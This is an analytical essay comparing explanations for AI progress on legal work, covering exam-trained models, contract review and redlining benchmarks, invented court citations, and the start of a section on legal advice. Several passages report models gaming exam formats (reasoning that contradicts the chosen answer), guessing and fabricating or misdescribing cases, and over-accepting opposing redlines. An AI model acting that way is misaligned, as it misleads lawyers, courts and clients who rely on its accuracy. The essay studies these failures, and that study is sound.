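The mistakes in the models' references fit the data-abundance explanation better. A law graduate checked every reference and found that 15% of the references to statutes were false, compared with 67% of the references to precedents. Many documents repeat an article of a legal code, while far fewer discuss any particular decision, so the gap looks like the weakness on rare facts that Kandpal and colleagues found.

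The models in the Polish and Japanese studies came out between March 2024 and May 2025. Much stronger ones have appeared since, so these marks are out of date.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that multiple-choice skill and writing skill differ much. Across 15 models, the ranking by multiple-choice accuracy was almost the same as the ranking by correctness of free-text answers, with a correlation of 0.94 (1 would mean an identical order). The free-text answers scored low, averaging 0.373 on an automatic scale from 0 to 1. But every model scored higher on the long, fully open answers than on the shorter ones, which suggests that openness itself was not the obstacle.

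A correlation across models can't show that practice on one format improves performance on the other, because a large, well-trained model will tend to be better at both. To find out whether the skill carries over, someone has to train a model on questions with an answer key and then test its writing.

### Training on questions with a key

Researchers have used tens of thousands of multiple-choice questions from China's national judicial examination to test AI models. Many have more than one correct option, and a model usually gets credit only if it chooses every correct option and no others.

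Cai and colleagues built Unilaw-R1 from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They first trained it to imitate worked answers from DeepSeek-R1, then used reinforcement learning in which most of the reward came from matching the answer key. Accuracy on 800 exam questions rose from 29.9% to 33.3% with imitation alone and to 39.5% with both steps. A version of Qwen with 32 billion parameters and none of this additional training scored 42.2%, slightly higher than the smaller trained model.

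The gains were smaller on two broader collections of legal tasks, which mix multiple choice with extraction and writing. They came to 4.3 and 5.7 percentage points. Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LegalΔ*, found a bigger drop even among tasks with a key. Reinforcement learning raised their 7-billion-parameter model by 10 points on the kinds of task it had practiced, such as predicting the charge or the sentence, and by about 2 points on other exam questions. (The model already got 77% of those right, so it had less room to improve.)

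The most informative experiment uses the same questions throughout and varies how answers are checked. In *CLARity*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 8,400 case-analysis questions from the Chinese exam. One version kept the multiple-choice format and used its answer key. Another removed the options and rewarded an answer only if it matched the reference text exactly. A third had a small model grade the open answers. The researchers then tested each trained model on multiple-choice questions and counted the answers that were both correct and consistent with the model's reasoning.

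| Training | Correct and consistent |
|---|---|
| None | 28.5% |
| Multiple choice, marked against the key | 45.0% |
| Open answers, exact match required | 25.6% |
| Open answers, marked by a small model | 26.1% |

The legal content was the same in each case, so a difference in the amount of text can't explain the result. This is good evidence that the check matters. An exact match is a very bad check for free text because a correct answer in different words gets no reward, so the model rarely has one to learn from. The test format also favored the model that had practiced multiple choice, which probably accounts for some of its lead.

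Very little of this gain carried over to writing. Training with the answer key doubled accuracy on the exam questions from 29.3% to 58.5%, but raised the score on open-ended legal tasks only from 24.9 to 26.6. GPT-4o got just 39.9% of the exam questions right, yet scored higher on the open-ended tasks, at 27.5. The open-ended score is crude. It measures how much of the wording overlaps, in order, with a reference answer, so it could easily miss better legal reasoning expressed in different words.

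There is also reason to doubt that the model learned much law. During training, the share of answers whose reasoning contradicted the chosen option rose from 7% to 31%. The researchers then turned each option into a separate statement and regrouped the statements at random, so that a model could not infer one option from the others. On these questions, 14.5% of answers were both correct and consistent before training, and 14.6% were after. So most of the apparent gain may have been skill at this kind of exam.

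Lin and colleagues got better results by adding a check that needs no legal knowledge. A second small model read the reasoning, identified which options it supported, and penalized the answer if the final choice was different. With this penalty and training questions built from regrouped options, the trained model scored 28.9% on the reshuffled exam. Its open-task score reached 27.2, about the same as GPT-4o's. Training on checkable questions can evidently teach something more general than test-taking, but the result depends on what the developer checks.

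These models are all small, and larger ones might transfer more of what they learn in other subjects to law. The *Unilaw-R1* results include DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which share a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters. R1 had much more reinforcement learning, largely on mathematics and programming. It scored 4.6 points higher than V3 on the Chinese exam questions, but only 0.5 and 1.5 points higher on the two broader collections. This suggests that training in other subjects improves legal performance modestly, and mostly in the part of law that has an answer key.

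Some developers have instead tried rewarding the written reasoning. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) reports that this produced better legal reasoning than rewarding only a correct final order. Training also took longer, about 42 hours instead of 19 on the same hardware.

Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *LexReward*, separately scored the parts of written analyses of Chinese civil cases. They began with a model already trained by imitation. When they rewarded only the final answer, the score for the final judgment rose from 36.1 to 37.6, but the score for citing the right statutes fell from 39.4 to 37.9. When they instead used a reward model trained on scores for the quality of each step, the judgment score reached 38.5 and the statute score held at 39.6, although identifying the point in dispute still got slightly worse. A language model did the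 marking in this study too, so given GPT-4o's marks for the Polish judgments, lawyers need to confirm gains of one or two points.

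## Contract review

Lawyers use "contract review" to mean three tasks. They find the clauses that matter, judge whether each one departs from the client's stated policy, and propose better wording, which they call redlining. These tasks differ a lot in how easy their answers are to check.

### One clause, three tasks

Suppose a company rents software from a supplier, and their contract says: "If more than half of the Customer's voting shares change hands, the Supplier may terminate this Agreement on 30 days' notice." Lawyers call this a change-of-control clause. If the customer's owners want to sell, a buyer may pay less because the company could lose its software a month after the sale.

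A researcher can test whether a model can find a clause by asking which section lets either party end the contract when the other gets new owners. If the answer is section 14.2, anyone can confirm it by reading the page, and a program can confirm it by comparing the passage the model quotes with one that a lawyer marked in advance.

Judging the clause requires a second document, such as the customer's written policy. Suppose that policy lets a supplier terminate only if the buyer is the supplier's competitor and only with at least 90 days' notice. Anyone can compare Section 14.2 with the policy and see that the section fails both conditions. The supplier's lawyer, working from a different policy, could correctly approve the same words. The check becomes less reliable if the policy uses a standard such as "reasonable notice".

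When redlining, the customer's lawyer might delete section 14.2, limit it to sales to competitors, extend the notice period, or keep it and ask for a refund of prepaid fees. It is easy to check whether the new wording meets the policy, but not whether it is the right request. That depends on how likely a sale is, how much the supplier wants the deal and what else the customer needs from it. The supplier's acceptance is a poor check, since suppliers most readily accept changes that take nothing away from them. Later events would be better evidence, but if nobody buys the company, the clause never takes effect and nobody learns whether changing it was worthwhile.

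### Finding a clause

*CUAD* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) provides the standard test material. The researchers collected 510 commercial contracts from EDGAR, the US Securities and Exchange Commission's free database of company filings. Law students with 70–100 hours of training marked the passages relevant to 41 kinds of clause, including change of control, and three more people verified each mark. The researchers valued this work at more than $2 million, so even when answers are easy to check, the answer key can be expensive to produce.

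The best model of the time, when set to find 80% of the relevant passages, was right about only 44% of the passages it flagged. The study has no score for lawyers, but one of its experiments bears on the two explanations. Extra pretraining on about 8 gigabytes of unlabeled contracts raised a model's score from 42.6 to 45.2 out of 100. Increasing the number of labeled contracts from about 40 to about 400 raised it from 27.6 to 42.6. A few hundred labeled contracts therefore helped far more than gigabytes of unlabeled ones. However, these small models needed labeled examples to learn the task at all, while current models can work from an instruction.

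*ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 newer models on CUAD's questions, using 102 of the contracts. GPT-4.1 mini did best, with an F1 score of 0.644. F1 combines the share of flagged clauses that are right with the share of relevant clauses found, and a perfect score is 1. The scoring is strict, because a model gets credit only if its quotation covers the whole marked passage. The answer key also has flaws. *LexGLUE* (2021), a collection of legal language tests, left CUAD out partly because CUAD's annotators had marked some things inconsistently, such as the names of the parties.

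Reasoning at length before answering lowered the F1 score in four of five comparisons between versions of Qwen3, an open model. Developers train this kind of reasoning largely with verifiable rewards, but its benefits evidently don't carry over automatically, even to a task with an answer key.

Vals AI's *Vals Legal AI Report*, published in February 2025, compares four commercial AI tools with lawyers. Law firms supplied realistic questions and reference answers. The tools answered the questions, as did a group of lawyers who did not know they were in a study. A language model graded the answers. The lawyers scored 71.1% on extracting information from documents, and the tools scored between 64.0% and 75.1%. The best tool's lead was not much larger than the margin of error.

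The tools did well when a question asked for one clearly headed clause. They often stopped too early when there were several relevant clauses, and none found all three warranty disclaimers in one contract. The hardest question asked for 40 items from three credit agreements. The lawyers got 39.2% of them, and the best tool, CoCounsel, got 61.7%.

Vendors could withdraw their results before publication, and at least one vendor is a Vals AI customer. Vendors also advertise the results. Thomson Reuters' *Benchmarking and evaluating AI solutions in legal work* claims that its product CoCounsel beat the lawyers by more than 10 points on each of four tasks. In Vals AI's figures, CoCounsel led the lawyers by about 2 points on extraction and trailed them by about 2 on writing chronologies.

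### Judging a clause against a policy

In February 2018 LawGeex, which sold contract-review software, tested its product against 20 US-trained lawyers at finding risks in non-disclosure agreements, short contracts in which people promise to keep information secret. LawGeex reported average accuracy of 94% for its software and 85% for the lawyers, and Above the Law's *Study Confirms* (2018) announced that AI had outperformed experienced attorneys. The software was a specialized product from before modern language models, so the result provides little evidence for or against either explanation of progress in those models.

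Six years later, Martin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2024) at Onit, another legal software company, tested language models on longer contracts in *Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers*. They used ten real procurement contracts and a playbook, a written list of what a client will accept. The answer key was the majority view of senior lawyers. In deciding whether a contract met each requirement, one version of GPT-4 and the outsourced reviewers both had an F1 score of 0.87, and junior lawyers scored 0.86.

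Models located the relevant passages less reliably than they judged them, which is the opposite of what should happen if ease of checking explained everything. The same version of GPT-4 scored only 0.69 for locating the passages behind its judgments. But the junior lawyers' scores also dropped, to 0.67, so the gap seems to come from the test rather than from anything specific to models. A judgment had only two possible values, which makes a lucky guess fairly likely, and when a contract omits a required term there may be no passage to locate.

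The senior lawyers agreed with each other less than the junior lawyers did, so even a written policy leaves room for dispute. The outsourced reviewers agreed with each other perfectly but did not always match the answer key.

Newer tests state the policy precisely enough for a program to do much of the marking. *PolicyGuard* (2026) uses 40 policies for non-disclosure agreements, each with written conditions for compliance and non-compliance. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) pairs each of 50 CUAD contracts with one of four policies, such as "risk-averse" or "vendor-standard", and checks the violations an AI system reports against a stored list.

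LegalOn's *The Contract Review Benchmark* (2026), another vendor study, gives the most detailed account of recent failures. LegalOn compared its own product with leading general-purpose models on 21 policy requirements and found that the general models often identified the right topic but missed the detail. They passed clauses that gave a sponsor the right to review a manuscript but not the required 30 days to do it, and contracts that met only one of two conditions. The equivalent mistake with section 14.2 would be to notice that the supplier must give notice but overlook that 30 days is less than 90.

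LegalOn's product ranked first, but it checked each requirement separately, while the other models checked all of them in one pass. Some of its advantage may therefore come from how LegalOn asked the questions. The study used a language model to pick the winners and did not include lawyers for comparison.

### Redlining

Lawyers beat every tool on two of the seven tasks in the Vals AI study, EDGAR research and redlining. In EDGAR research, the lawyers scored 70.1% and the only tool that took part scored 55.2%. In redlining, the lawyers scored 79.7%, Harvey 65.0% and Vincent AI 53.6%. The report's text gives Harvey's redlining score as 59.4%, but only 65.0% is consistent with the average in the report's table.

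Most of the redlining questions gave the lawyers and tools a specific change to make, such as bringing a clause into line with a standard one. They rarely had to decide what to ask for, and their answers were easier to check than most redlines. The tools did well with clauses in plain text but had trouble telling old wording from new in a marked-up document. They also tended to paste in standard wording when the task required a careful adjustment. Vals AI tested the vendors' general assistants instead of their dedicated redlining features, so part of the gap may reflect how those assistants handle files.

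RedlineBench, from June 2026, comes closer to a real negotiation. The AI company micro1 built it with Crosby, which sells AI-assisted contract review. Attorneys negotiated software contracts over four turns in three scenarios and wrote yes-or-no criteria for what a good redline should do at each turn. Several attorneys handled the same situations independently, so that no one attorney's preferences would decide the scores. Models then took a turn in the same negotiations, and a panel of three language models graded their edits by majority vote.

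| Model | Overall | Opening turn | Later turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.5% | 30.3% | 55.3–58.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 (one run) | 47.3% | 22.6% | 53.7–58.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 45.1% | 21.9% | 50.7–55.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.4% | 17.9% | 50.0–58.8% |

All four models did worst on the opening turn, when they had to choose what to change in a document nobody had marked up yet. The attorneys agreed most about what mattered on that same turn. The models' higher scores on later turns are partly misleading, because they accepted nearly everything. They passed 80–99% of the criteria that called for accepting the other side's change, but only 6–50% of those that called for rejecting it. They also rewrote much more than necessary, with average edits of 318 to 518 characters, compared with 101 for the attorneys.

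Artificial Lawyer's *Crosby Starts Contract Benchmark, Launches Agent Research Group* (2026) reports Crosby's finding that human lawyers are still better than AI. However, micro1 doesn't report how attorneys would score on the criteria it used to grade AI. If a second attorney would meet only 60% of a colleague's criteria, micro1's 50.5% is a much better result than it looks.

Writing contract language does not seem to be the main obstacle. LawSites' *AI tools match or exceed human lawyers in contract drafting benchmark study* (2025) describes a LegalBenchmarks.ai test of 30 drafting tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced a reliable first draft 73.3% of the time, compared with 56.7% for the lawyers overall and 70% for the best of them. Its lead over the best lawyer amounts to one draft out of 30. But writing a first draft, like producing whole documents as AI agents now do, does not require responding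 to another party's changes.

Training a model to redline requires a substitute for good judgment. *Streamlining Industrial Contract Management with Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2025) scores a revision by its predicted acceptability, based on a database of past revisions. This score is automatic, but training on it could reinforce the habit of giving in. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) instead simulates later events to evaluate contracts that models have negotiated. It translates each contract into numerical constraints, assumes a 5% rate of violations and calculates each party's expected gain. That works when researchers specify everything that can happen, but the customer in the example would have to estimate the chance of a takeover.

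General progress in reasoning may not always have improved redlining. In LegalOn's *GPT-5.1*, GPT-5.1's edits were closer to those of the company's attorneys in 67% of comparisons with GPT-5, but in only 57% of comparisons with the older GPT-4.1. GPT-5 may therefore have been worse at redlining than GPT-4.1, even though it had much more training in reasoning. A vendor's win rates are weak evidence for this, particularly since one model can beat another for reasons that don't apply to a third.

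### Unusual contracts

EDGAR supplies many commercial contracts, but companies have to file only certain kinds, and most private agreements never become public. If abundant data explains AI progress, models should therefore be less accurate on unusual types of contract, even when the contract itself contains the answer.

Liu and colleagues come closest to testing this, but they compare types of clause. GPT-4.1 mini had F1 scores of about 0.9 when finding the parties and the governing law, and close to zero for uncapped liability and joint ownership of intellectual property. This fits the prediction, but unusual clauses also tend to be harder to recognize. A governing-law clause usually has its own heading, while uncapped liability may appear as an exception in a long clause about something else.

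Neither Liu and colleagues nor Hendrycks and colleagues break their scores down by type of contract. CUAD would be a weak test anyway. It covers 25 types but has only three non-compete agreements, and because all its contracts are public, a model may have been trained on even the rare ones. A better test would use the same questions for public and private contracts of the same type and length. Onit's ten procurement contracts were real and probably never published, and GPT-4 still matched the junior lawyers on them. But procurement contracts are among the most common kinds, so this result doesn't show how models handle unusual ones.

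### What explains the decline

Redlining was harder than extraction for two AI tools in the Vals AI study, but not for the lawyers. The lawyers scored 8.6 points higher on redlining than on extraction, while Harvey scored 10.1 points lower and Vincent AI 15.6 points lower. The verifiability explanation predicts this pattern, but so does the data-abundance explanation, because negotiations are mostly private. EDGAR might show the final wording of section 14.2, but not the versions the parties rejected or their reasons.

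Judging a contract against a client's playbook separates the two explanations slightly better. Clients keep their playbooks private, so a model's training data probably contains few of them, but an answer is easy to check against one. GPT-4's result with Onit's playbook therefore favors the checkable-answers explanation, though only weakly, because the researchers supplied the playbook and the model didn't need to have learned one in training.

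The opening turn in RedlineBench is harder to explain by verifiability. Agreement among attorneys makes a usable check possible, but the models did worst where the attorneys agreed most. A defender of the verifiability explanation could reply that agreed answers help a model only if developers collect many of them and train on them, which is expensive when each answer requires several attorneys. The shortage of published negotiations explains the result at least as well.

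Missing commercial context is another possible cause, since a reviewer must know whether the owners plan to sell to redline section 14.2 well. It cannot be the whole cause, because Vals AI gave the lawyers and the tools the same instructions, and the models in RedlineBench had a playbook and a description of the deal. But the lawyers also knew from experience what other parties will accept, and much of that knowledge is never written down. The models' readiness to agree may instead come from training that rewards answers people like.

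On balance, the verifiability explanation predicts that models will do worse at redlining clauses than at finding them, as they do. This result does not count against the data abundance explanation, because both checks and relevant text are scarcer for redlining. To distinguish the two explanations, a developer could train one copy of a model on a large private archive of negotiations and another on opening redlines scored by a panel of attorneys, then test both on new deals.

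## Legal research and invented citations

AI models have invented many court cases, and lawyers have been citing them in court filings since at least 2023, when a New York attorney submitted a brief with six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Both explanations seem to predict that models will rarely do this. Courts publish their decisions, so models can learn from millions of them, and anyone with a legal database can look up whether a cited case exists. For the same reasons, legal research should suit AI better than negotiation does.

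### Three ways to check a citation

An American case citation works like an address. "995 F.2d 348" means page 348 of volume 995 of the *Federal Reporter*, second series, which prints decisions of the federal appeals courts. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives an example that pairs this address with the name *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*. The address is real, but the case printed there is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum*. A program can look up the address and compare the names in seconds.

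Showing that a case does not exist is harder than showing that it does, because the database has to be complete. A real decision that is missing from the database looks the same as an invented one. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) argues that the rate of invented citations a study reports depends on how much case law its reference database covers.

Checking a quotation requires the full text of the decision. A program can then search for the quoted words, and it will catch even a harmless change, such as "exclusions" where the court wrote "carve-outs".

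Somebody has to read a case to check whether it supports the proposition it is cited for. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, found that Westlaw's AI research tool cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* for the rule that a lender who receives the collateral has recovered part of the money it lent. The case exists and discusses that issue, but the Court held the opposite. Even a correct summary can mislead if a later court overruled the decision, and lawyers may dispute how far a precedent reaches.

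This last check is still fairly reliable for ordinary research questions. When a second expert regraded 48 of the answers in that study as accurate, incomplete or hallucinated, the two grades matched 85% of the time. If the graders' mistakes were independent, each grader was wrong about 8% of the time. The main problem is that every grade takes up an expert's time.

### What the early tests found

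In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked four language models about federal cases. They drew 5,000 cases at random from each of the Supreme Court, the appeals courts and the district courts, where most federal cases start. The models had no database to search. On questions with a recorded answer, such as who wrote the opinion, GPT-4 was wrong 58% of the time and Llama 2 88% of the time. GPT-4 did only slightly better than chance when asked whether the Supreme Court had affirmed or reversed the lower court.

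For questions without a recorded answer, Dahl and colleagues asked the same model twice and counted contradictions, since two contradictory answers can't both be right. By this measure, GPT-4 misstated the central holding of at least 60% of Supreme Court cases and 83% of appeals court cases. The true figures could be higher, because this method misses mistakes that the model makes both times.

Error rates were lowest for the Supreme Court and highest for the district courts. This fits the data-abundance explanation, but the comparison isn't quite fair. When asked which court decided a case, GPT-4 made no errors on Supreme Court cases and was wrong on about 83% of district court cases. The model can identify the Supreme Court from the citation alone, because only that court's decisions appear in the *U.S. Reports*, while a district court citation leaves 94 possible courts.

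Comparing Supreme Court cases with one another avoids this problem. Dahl and colleagues ranked the cases by how central they are in the network of citations between decisions, which is a reasonable proxy for how much lawyers have written about them. Errors became less common as prominence rose, and for three of the four models they fell steeply above the 90th percentile. The models did worst on the oldest and newest cases. Kandpal and colleagues found the same pattern for rare facts in general.

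In spring 2024, Magesh and colleagues put about 200 questions to commercial tools that retrieve material from legal databases, an approach the vendors had advertised as a way to avoid or even eliminate hallucinations. Two of the tools gave false or misleading information more than one time in six, and Westlaw's tool did so a third of the time. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, which left more room for mistakes.

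In this study, a hallucination is either a false statement or a citation that does not support its statement. Most of the examples Magesh and colleagues describe involve real cases. When asked for notable opinions written by a judge who never existed, Lexis+ AI gave a real case decided by another judge. Westlaw's tool produced the claim that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which no state court can do.

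The benefit of retrieval fits both explanations, because retrieval gives the model the relevant text and ties citations to documents that exist. But the tools still got holdings backwards when they could search the law they needed, so a shortage of text cannot explain these errors. Most of the remaining mistakes could be caught only by reading the case.

### AI products and lawyers on the same questions

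In October 2025, Vals AI published a study of legal research in its *VLAIR* series. Law firms supplied 200 questions on American law with reference answers, and the organizers later dropped one question because of an error. ChatGPT, three specialist products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and a group of lawyers answered the questions in July 2025. The lawyers could use anything except generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

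The AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%. Accuracy made up 50% of each score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and presentation 10%. ChatGPT was about as accurate as the specialist products, but scored 6 points lower than their average for sources. The study gives no rate of invented citations, since an answer could lose the same source marks for citing a weak case or leaving out an important one.

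The lawyers led on four of the ten question types. Vals AI attributes this to their handling of context, complex comparisons between jurisdictions and syntheses that call for judgment. One question asked about California's remedies when a "sponsor" sells through an unlicensed "broker". The lawyers recognized it as a question about selling securities and got full marks. The AI products mistook it for a real estate question or missed the right provision, and scored between 3% and 80%.

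The lawyers won their questions by an average of 9 points, and the AI products won theirs by an average of 31. Part of the AI lead probably comes from length, because the lawyers' short answers often left out things that the reference answer included, although the lawyers had fewer scores of zero. Vendors could withdraw, as in the earlier Vals study, and those that had signed up for legal research in that study chose not to take part in this one.

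### Newer models

Liu and colleagues tested whether newer models invent fewer cases. They gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight ChatGPT models that had each been the default for free users, and checked more than 8,000 citations. Early GPT-3.5 models invented or misnamed about 25% of the cases they cited. The rate fell to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, but rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, from late 2025.

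The rarity of the cited cases does not explain this trend on its own. GPT-3.5 mostly cited famous cases, with the median case cited more than 500 times in other decisions. The GPT-4o models cited much less famous ones, with a median as low as 105, yet invented far fewer citations. The models' training, or their tendency to cite anything at all, must also have changed.

The same researchers planted errors in excerpts from real briefs to see whether AI could catch them. GPT-5, with search tools, found 84%. Judging from its overall score, nearly six in ten of its warnings were false alarms, though it also found a few mistakes in the original briefs. It caught 95% of altered quotations and 83% of misdescribed holdings, but only 53% of wrong page numbers. Free databases often leave out page numbers, which should otherwise be easy to check.

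*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested what models do when none of the available authorities is right. It used CaseHOLD, a set of passages in which a judge cites a case and summarizes its holding in brackets. The summary is removed, and a model must choose it from five options. Because the judge has already written the correct answer, making an answer key for this kind of legal support takes little work. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of six generative models, chose correctly 88% of the time.

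Demir then replaced the correct holding in 1,670 of the 5,314 passages with a similar one from another case and let the models answer "none of these". On the altered passages, Gemini still picked a holding 38% of the time, and GPT-4o mini, an older model, did so 86% of the time. These were inexpensive models on low reasoning settings, so the most capable current systems may well do better.

A model called Jev, which gives a probability for each option instead of writing text, was more cautious and picked a wrong holding in 30% of the altered passages. But it chose "none of these" for 26% of the passages that did have a correct answer, compared with less than 8% for every generative model. That may be a good tradeoff for a lawyer, because an unnecessary warning leads to another search, while a wrong citation could end up in a brief.

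### Jurisdictions with less text

If AI progress depends on abundant text, models should know the law of busy, much-discussed courts better than that of quiet ones. Dahl and colleagues compared models' results across the regional federal appeals courts and found the best results for the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, followed by courts in the Northeast. Results tended to be worse in the middle of the country, but they were worst for the D.C. Circuit, which many lawyers consider the most influential.

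The D.C. result does not refute the data-abundance explanation, because a court's influence is not the same as the amount of text about it. The First Circuit, centered on Boston, is harder to explain, because it is one of the smallest circuits and the models did well on it. Guessing may also distort the comparison. The models tended to name well-known courts and judges too often, and a model that guesses "Ninth Circuit" by default will score well on Ninth Circuit cases even if it has learned little about them.

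In the Vals study, scores were 14 points lower on the 14 questions that involved the law of more than one jurisdiction. The lawyers' scores also dropped, but ChatGPT's did not. These questions require more searching and comparison, so the drop is weak evidence about places with less written law.

Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Case Law*, studied a narrow field, South Korean fire-safety rules. They wrote questions that can only be answered from two linked provisions, then withheld one provision, so the correct response was that the question could not be answered. Models with extra training on the subject were more likely to answer anyway. Models trained before a 2022 reform also often gave the superseded standards.

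Isolating the effect of text would require asking a model the same questions about California and Wyoming law, then supplying the relevant decisions and seeing whether the difference in its answers disappears.

### Court filings

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer, has kept a public database of court matters involving AI-generated errors since April 2023. It contained 1,870 matters on 11 August 2026. By October, according to Demir, it contained 2,203, of which 1,264 dated from 2026. When the total was about 1,600, The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) attributed 1,116 of them to the United States.

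In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a federal case in New York, 14 of the 60 cases cited did not exist. The court responded in February 2026 with a default judgment, meaning the party that cited them lost without a decision on the merits, and issued an order on legal fees in October.

The database can't show how often AI makes mistakes, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI or how many citations those filings contained. If three times as many people used AI and each was half as likely to file an invented case, the count would rise by 50% even though the tools, or the people using them, had become twice as reliable. Judges and opponents have also learned to look for these errors, and volunteers report many of the cases.

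In *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority*, Lee counts 38 decisions in the United Kingdom and calls that a minimum, but he cautions that AI use is not confirmed in every suspected case.

Even the direction of the trend is unclear. Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports research showing that the number of new cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. This is compatible with Charlotin's rising count, which is cumulative and so keeps growing even when there are fewer new cases each quarter. The recent quarters may also look low because some of their cases have not yet been discovered.

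### Why models still invent cases

Citations are easy to imitate because they follow a fixed format. A model that has seen thousands of them can produce a plausible name, volume and page without having learned about any particular case. It may also be unable to tell a rare case from one that doesn't exist. *PhantomBench* (2026) reports that models behave much the same way with invented concepts as with rare real ones.

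Lack of knowledge explains why a model can't name the right case. It does not explain why the model names a wrong one instead of admitting that it doesn't know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that both training and the usual tests reward guessing. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a guess with probability p of being right earns p on average, and "I don't know" earns nothing. Guessing therefore pays however small p is. If a wrong answer instead costs k points, a guess earns

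p − k(1 − p)

on average, which is more than zero only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). With a penalty of 9 points, the model should answer only if it is more than 90% sure.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can create the same incentive. Suppose a model tries eight times to name a case, admits ignorance seven times and guesses correctly once. The average score is 0.125, so training makes the lucky guess more likely and the admissions of ignorance less likely. Demir cites a comparison across twenty datasets in which training for reasoning sometimes made models worse at declining to answer. Checkable answers therefore protect against invention only if the reward also scores a wrong answer lower than no answer.

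Dahl and colleagues' results suggest that a model can easily be led to guess. When they asked GPT-3.5 for a quotation from an appeals court case, its error rate was zero. After they showed it three examples of such questions with answers, its error rate was 100%. It could hardly have been able to quote every case correctly in the first test and none in the second. Refusals did not count as errors, so it most likely declined to quote at first, and the examples then led it to make something up.

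A developer could penalize invented cases during training, but OpenAI and its competitors publish too little about their training to show how far they do this. A product could also look up every citation before showing it. Lawyers are the last people who can check citations before filing, and they sometimes fail to do so. In the Louisiana case that The Straits Times describes, a law clerk had found fabricated quotations in a draft. The attorney asked Claude to fix them and filed the result without reading it, and the judge found seven more quotations that were false or misrepresented.

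Many of the people who file invented cases have no lawyer. Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) reports that 83% of the Canadian decisions in one collection involved people representing themselves. They may not know that a chatbot can invent a case, and they often can't afford the commercial databases that let a large law firm check a citation in seconds.

Invented citations count against a simple version of each explanation. The body of case law is huge, but little has been written about most individual cases, and an easy check changes a model's behavior only if someone builds it into the training or the product. The data-abundance explanation better predicts which cases a model will get wrong, while the verifiability explanation better explains the commercial tools, whose citations lead to real documents but whose descriptions of those documents can still be false.

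### Are the errors changing?

Charlotin's database does not yet show invented cases becoming rarer or misdescribed ones making up more of the errors, although one would expect both as more people and products look up citations automatically. Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026) gives July figures of roughly 1,800 matters, of which about 1,500 involved invented cases and about 750, or 42%, involved misrepresented ones. (One matter can involve both.) In Demir's October figures, 933 of 2,203 matters involved misrepresentation, which is also 42%.

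Three months is a short time, and the July figures are rounded. The share also depends on whether one counts matters or individual errors. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) describes an analysis that classed 53% of 3,609 errors in American filings as invented citations, 26% as misrepresented cases and 20% as false quotations.

The Canadian collection gives weak evidence that the share of decisions involving invented cases is falling. On 24 September 2026 it held 258 decisions, 215 of which (83%) involved invented cases. By 4 November it had grown by 26 decisions, and the number involving invented cases had grown by 15, or 58% of the increase. With so few added decisions, the difference could easily be chance.

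All these collections probably undercount misdescribed cases. A clerk who can't find a case knows at once that something is wrong, but noticing a false description of a real case requires reading the decision closely. If courts start reading more closely, the recorded share of misdescribed cases will rise even if the filings stay the same.

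## Open-ended legal advice

Legal research begins with a question someone has already framed. A client seeking advice usually brings a situation instead, describes only part of it and may not know which parts matter. The adviser has to find the legal issues, ask for the missing facts, weigh the risks and recommend what to do.

### A severance offer

Suppose an American employee writes: "I've lost my job. The company will pay me 12 weeks' salary if I sign a release by Friday. Should I sign?" A release is a promise not to sue. She doesn't mention that she is 52, that the company has 300 employees and dismissed three of her colleagues on the same day, or that she complained about unpaid overtime a month ago.

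Her age matters because federal law restricts how anyone aged 40 or over can give up an age discrimination claim. The employer must allow at least 21 days to consider the offer, or 45 if it makes the offer to a group, and another 7 days to back out after signing. The Friday deadline breaks this rule, but an adviser can't know that without asking her age.

| Part of the advice | How well anyone can check it |
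|---|---|
| How long she has to decide | Well, by reading the statute, once her age and the number of dismissals are known |
| How much overtime the company owes her | Well, from her hours and pay, if she has records |
| Whether the release covers the overtime claim | Partly: the wording is easy to read, but courts disagree about when a private agreement can give up such a claim |
| Which facts to ask her for | Partly: lawyers would agree on some questions and not on others |
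| Whether to sign, or how much more to ask for | Poorly: it depends on her savings, her nerves and the employer's, and she can only try one course |

A model that simply answered her message could give an accurate account of severance agreements and never mention that she has more time.

### How researchers test advice

Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, collected 500 legal questions that lawyers wrote from their own work or from what clients ask them. Nearly half are questions a non-expert would ask. The researchers work at Scale AI, a company that sells training data to AI developers. For each question, the lawyer also wrote a rubric of 10 to 30 yes-or-no criteria, each with a weight between −10 and +10. A grading model, OpenAI's o4-mini, decides which criteria an answer meets, and the score is

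(sum of the weights of all criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights)

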